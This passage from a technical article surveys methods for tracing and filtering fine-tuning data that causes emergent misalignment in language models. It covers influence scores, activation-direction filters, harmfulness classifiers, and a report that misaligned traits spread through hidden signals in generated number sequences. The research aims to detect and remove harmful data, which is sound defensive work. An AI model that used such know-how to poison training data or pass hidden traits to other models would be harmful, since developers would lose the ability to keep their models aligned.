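The contrast removes only what good and bad completions share. If the bad ones also tend to be shorter, the target gradient will partly reflect length.

### Retraining without the highest-scoring examples

Paulo and colleagues used three datasets of wrong or unsafe advice, about cars, careers and education. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B with LoRA for one epoch on 5,900 examples from each. To measure misalignment, they asked 44 questions ten times each and counted a response as misaligned if a judge rated it below 3. The judge considered more than 95% of the model's responses aligned before fine-tuning, but about 45% were misaligned after training on the career advice.

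They scored the examples by the cosine similarity of compressed LoRA gradients at the last checkpoint, and also with the curvature-based EK-FAC. They then removed 20% of the data (1,180 examples) and retrained the model 12 times, with four random initialisations and three data orders. These are the results for career advice:

| Examples removed | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
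| Random 20% | hardly changed |
| 20% with the highest influence | about 40% |
| 20% with the lowest influence | almost 55% |
| 20% most harmful according to WildGuard | no significant change |
| 20% least harmful according to WildGuard | about 47% |

With 12 models and 440 responses from each, the five-point reduction is unlikely to be sampling noise. Shorter training doesn't explain it either, because the results were almost the same when Paulo and colleagues repeated some of the remaining examples to keep the number of training steps constant. Ranking the examples by length or training loss had little or no effect, so the scores don't just reflect length or loss.

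Removing bad advice can make a model worse, because the amount of bad data seems to matter less than its average content. Training on a random 5% of the data gave a slightly higher misalignment rate than training on all of it, and removing the weakest examples leaves a more harmful mixture. The scores are therefore useful for ranking these examples, but a developer can't add them up to predict the misalignment rate, since each example doesn't contribute a fixed amount.

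Paulo and colleagues used the same questions for the target gradient and the test, so they checked whether this overlap affected the results. Computing scores from only half the questions and testing on all of them gave much the same results. Scores based on one type of question, such as everyday personal advice, also worked for the other types, although they sometimes worked slightly better for their own type.

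### Low-scored examples are not harmless

Removing the highest- and lowest-scoring examples doesn't test the order of those in between, so Paulo and colleagues sorted the examples by score, divided them into ten equal groups and trained a separate model on each. The misalignment rate generally rose with the score, though not at every step. The model trained on the top group had a rate about 20 points higher than one trained on a random tenth of the data, and the bottom group's model had a rate about 20 points lower.

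The lower rate is still far above the original model's. In a similar test with 5% of the data, fine-tuning on one selection led to a misalignment rate of up to 60% and on another to 20%, compared with less than 5% before fine-tuning. A developer who kept only the low-scoring examples would therefore still get a misaligned model.

The lowest-ranked examples may be an exception. Paulo and colleagues trained models on 1% of the data (59 examples), repeated to match the full dataset's number of training steps. The top 1% produced most of the full dataset's misalignment, while the bottom 1% barely raised the misalignment rate. They conclude that between 1% and 5% of the examples may not actively cause misalignment.

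The examples give some idea of why scores differ. One high-scoring answer tells a person returning to work to explain a career gap by claiming to have been undercover for an intelligence agency. A low-scoring one recommends a beginners' course to a software engineer with 14 years of experience, which is poor advice but not absurd. Influence correlated moderately with a language model's ratings of how wrong and how overconfident the advice was. But selecting data by these ratings changed the misalignment rate less than selecting by influence did.

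Part of the difference may be because the lowest-scoring examples teach the narrow task less well. After training on the lowest-scoring 20%, the model gave bad advice within the training domain slightly less than 80% of the time, compared with about 95% after training on all the examples.

### Curvature and transfer between models

EK-FAC gave only slightly better results than cosine similarity, which is much faster to compute. Paulo and colleagues therefore used cosine similarity to repeat the experiment on ten models from the Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and Llama 3 families. For every model, removing the top 20% of examples led to less misalignment than removing the bottom 20%. Gradients did much better here than in Li and colleagues' harmful-data test, where the inner product often ranked harmless examples first. Cosine similarity and the contrastive target probably both help, but the experiments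 also differ in other ways.

The examples that mattered most differed from model to model. For car advice, the rank correlations between different models' scores were mostly 0.3 to 0.6, and for the other two datasets some were negative. Scores from two training runs of the same model had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. When Paulo and colleagues filtered OLMo's training data with another model's scores, the misalignment rate usually moved in the right direction, but by less than with OLMo's own scores. Models from the same family were not clearly better substitutes. A developer can use a different model to get a rough ranking, but should compute the scores with the model being trained if the exact choice of examples matters.

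### Why the better classifier was not the better filter

The career dataset is a hard test for WildGuard because it contains only bad advice, and the classifier correctly labels every example as harmful. Its probabilities still rank the examples to some extent, but it isn't designed to distinguish between degrees of bad advice. Paulo and colleagues' other test, on an equal mix of good and bad advice, was fairer to the classifier. WildGuard's AUC (the probability that a random bad example ranks above a random good one) was almost perfect there, and EK-FAC's was lower. Yet removing the top 20% of examples by EK-FAC left slightly less misalignment than removing the top 20% by WildGuard.

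The AUC compares bad examples only with good ones, so it doesn't measure whether the most damaging of the bad examples come first. Suppose a dataset has 500 good examples and 500 bad ones. Of the bad ones, 100 do five units of damage each and 400 do one unit each, for a total of 900, and assume for simplicity that the damage adds up. A developer wants to remove 200 examples:

| Method | Good examples removed | Bad examples removed | Damage removed |
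|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect classifier that ignores the amount of damage | 0 | 200, about 40 of them the worst kind | 360 (40%) |
| Score that ranks by damage but makes some mistakes | 8 | 192, including all 100 of the worst kind | 592 (66%) |

In Paulo and colleagues' experiment, the top 20% of examples was all bad advice for WildGuard and 96% for EK-FAC, so both methods had more than enough bad examples to choose from. If the developer could remove half the data instead, the perfect classifier would remove all the bad examples, while the influence score would leave some in and remove some good ones. Influence scores are most useful when the developer can't remove everything suspicious, or when nearly all of it looks equally bad.

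### Using a direction inside the model as the target

Kowal and colleagues' method, Concept Influence, uses a direction in the model's activations as the target. Let $a(q;\theta)$ be the activations at one layer when the model processes a response $q$, and let $v$ be a direction that represents a trait such as "evil". The gradient of $f_v(q;\theta)=v\cdot a(q;\theta)$ then replaces the gradient of the target loss. With the sign chosen so that a positive score means training on $z$ strengthens the trait, the score is

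$$-\nabla f_v(q;\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z;\theta)$$

Kowal and colleagues simplify this until no gradients are left. They first replace the inverse Hessian with the identity matrix, which leaves an inner product of two gradients. By the chain rule, each gradient is the product of two parts. One is the matrix $J$ of derivatives of the layer's activations with respect to the parameters, and the other is a derivative with respect to the activations themselves. For the trait, the second part is simply $v$. The score becomes

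$$-v^\top J_q J_z^\top\,\nabla_a\ell(z)$$

They then replace $J_qJ_z^\top$ with the identity matrix too, which leaves $-v\cdot\nabla_a\ell(z)$. The vector $-\nabla_a\ell(z)$ is the direction in which the activations would have to move to make the training answer more likely. As a substitute for it, they take the difference between the activations for the training answer $y$ and those for the model's own answer $y'$ to the same prompt $x$:

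$$\text{projection difference}=v\cdot\big[a(x,y)-a(x,y')\big]$$

Dropping the model's own answer gives the simplest score, $v\cdot a(x,y)$, called the vector filter. Computing it takes one pass through the model per example.

| Method | Seconds per 1,000 examples |
|---|---|
| Influence function | 1,161 |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 |
| Projection difference | 142 |
| Vector filter | 57 |

The times for the two gradient methods don't include estimating the inverse Hessian, so the real difference is larger. At these rates, scoring the 270,000 examples in the LESS pool would take about 87 hours with an influence function and just over four hours with the vector filter.

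But the simplifications discard the matrix $J_qJ_z^\top$, which describes how a parameter change from training on $z$ carries over to the activations on $q$. That is much of what an influence score is supposed to estimate. The vector filter also ignores what the model already does. Suppose that in one example the projection onto $v$ is 3.0 for the training answer and 2.9 for the model's own answer, and in a second example the two values are 2.0 and 0. The vector filter ranks the first example higher, although training on the second would probably change the model much more. Ranking by the projection differences, which are 0.1 and 2.0, puts the examples in the right order.

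Kowal and colleagues tested the scores by retraining Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on four datasets: extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and wrong solutions to GSM8K problems. Half of each dataset was harmless. Removing the highest-scoring examples substantially lowered a judge's rating of how evil the model was, and training on only the top 10% to 20% could make the model more evil than training on the full dataset. For Qwen, Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets.

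The scores that need less compute did well when the training data resembled the test questions, as with opinions and medical advice. On the wrong maths solutions, the vector filter sometimes failed completely to identify the harmful examples, and projection difference was less reliable. This may be because a single wrong solution does not activate an "evil" direction, even if training on many of them makes the model worse.

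They also tried the scores on OpenAssistant, a real collection of human-written conversations, about 2% to 3% of which are toxic. Training Qwen2-7B on all the English conversations raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on the 5% that the vector filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score but an evil score of 0.8. Some of this improvement may come from using less data, because the evil score rose with the amount of training data.

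A strong activation also doesn't prove that a text would cause the behaviour. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) ranked a million web documents by how strongly they activated features linked to misalignment. The top documents included many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these human-written documents did not reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on synthetic question-and-answer pairs based on the same content did. So the form of the answers or the style of machine-written text seems to matter as well as the subject, which a score based only on activations can miss.

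### When a harmfulness classifier is enough

A classifier is the simpler choice when the harm is visible in the text and the developer can remove everything it flags. It needs no misaligned model, target examples or gradients, and its labels can be used for any model. It can also be better at recognising safe answers to harmful requests. When Jiao and colleagues added safe refusals to the data, the WildGuard classifier's score stayed at about 0.82. On Llama 3.1 8B, the score for hidden-state similarity fell from 0.989 to 0.585, and LESS also did much worse. Hidden-state similarity therefore worked best when the data contained no refusals, and WildGuard worked best when it did. The choice of classifier also matters, since OpenAI's moderation tool scored below 0.27 both with and without the refusals.

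Classifiers are less useful when the harmful data looks ordinary. He et al. (2024) found that some ordinary-looking fine-tuning data can weaken a model's safety training. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) used gradients to filter such data from the 939,343 examples of Tülu 3. They removed the 20% whose gradients were most similar to those of unsafe responses and trained four models on the rest. All four did better in safety tests than models trained on data filtered by a language-model judge, and their general abilities were mostly unchanged.

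This filter needed much less computation than LESS. Reddy and colleagues used a model with 600 million parameters and computed gradients only for its last four blocks, which took about an hour on eight H100 GPUs. The scores were useful for models from other families, so imperfect transfer can be good enough for a rough filter. But removing more data didn't always help, and in a test on Llama 3.2 1B, removing 40% gave no benefit with either method. Both methods also removed at least a third of the examples in two safety-training datasets, and the gradient filter removed some plain refusals.

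Reddy and colleagues also tested whether gradients could distinguish insecure code from closely matched secure code, using the misaligned model's harmful answers to non-coding questions as targets. The AUC (0.5 is chance) was 0.865 for a Mistral model but only 0.604 for a Qwen model. Gradients can therefore link training data to behaviour very different from that data, but for some models the link is too weak to identify individual examples reliably.

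Some harmful data contains nothing that a content filter could recognise. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026) reports that training on number sequences generated by a misaligned model can make another model misaligned, even after numbers with bad associations, such as 666, are removed. The developer may then do better to discard everything from that source than to score each example. If the model is already misaligned, the developer may be able to repair it without finding the cause, because OpenAI found that a small amount of further fine-tuning, even on unrelated data, can reverse emergent misalignment.
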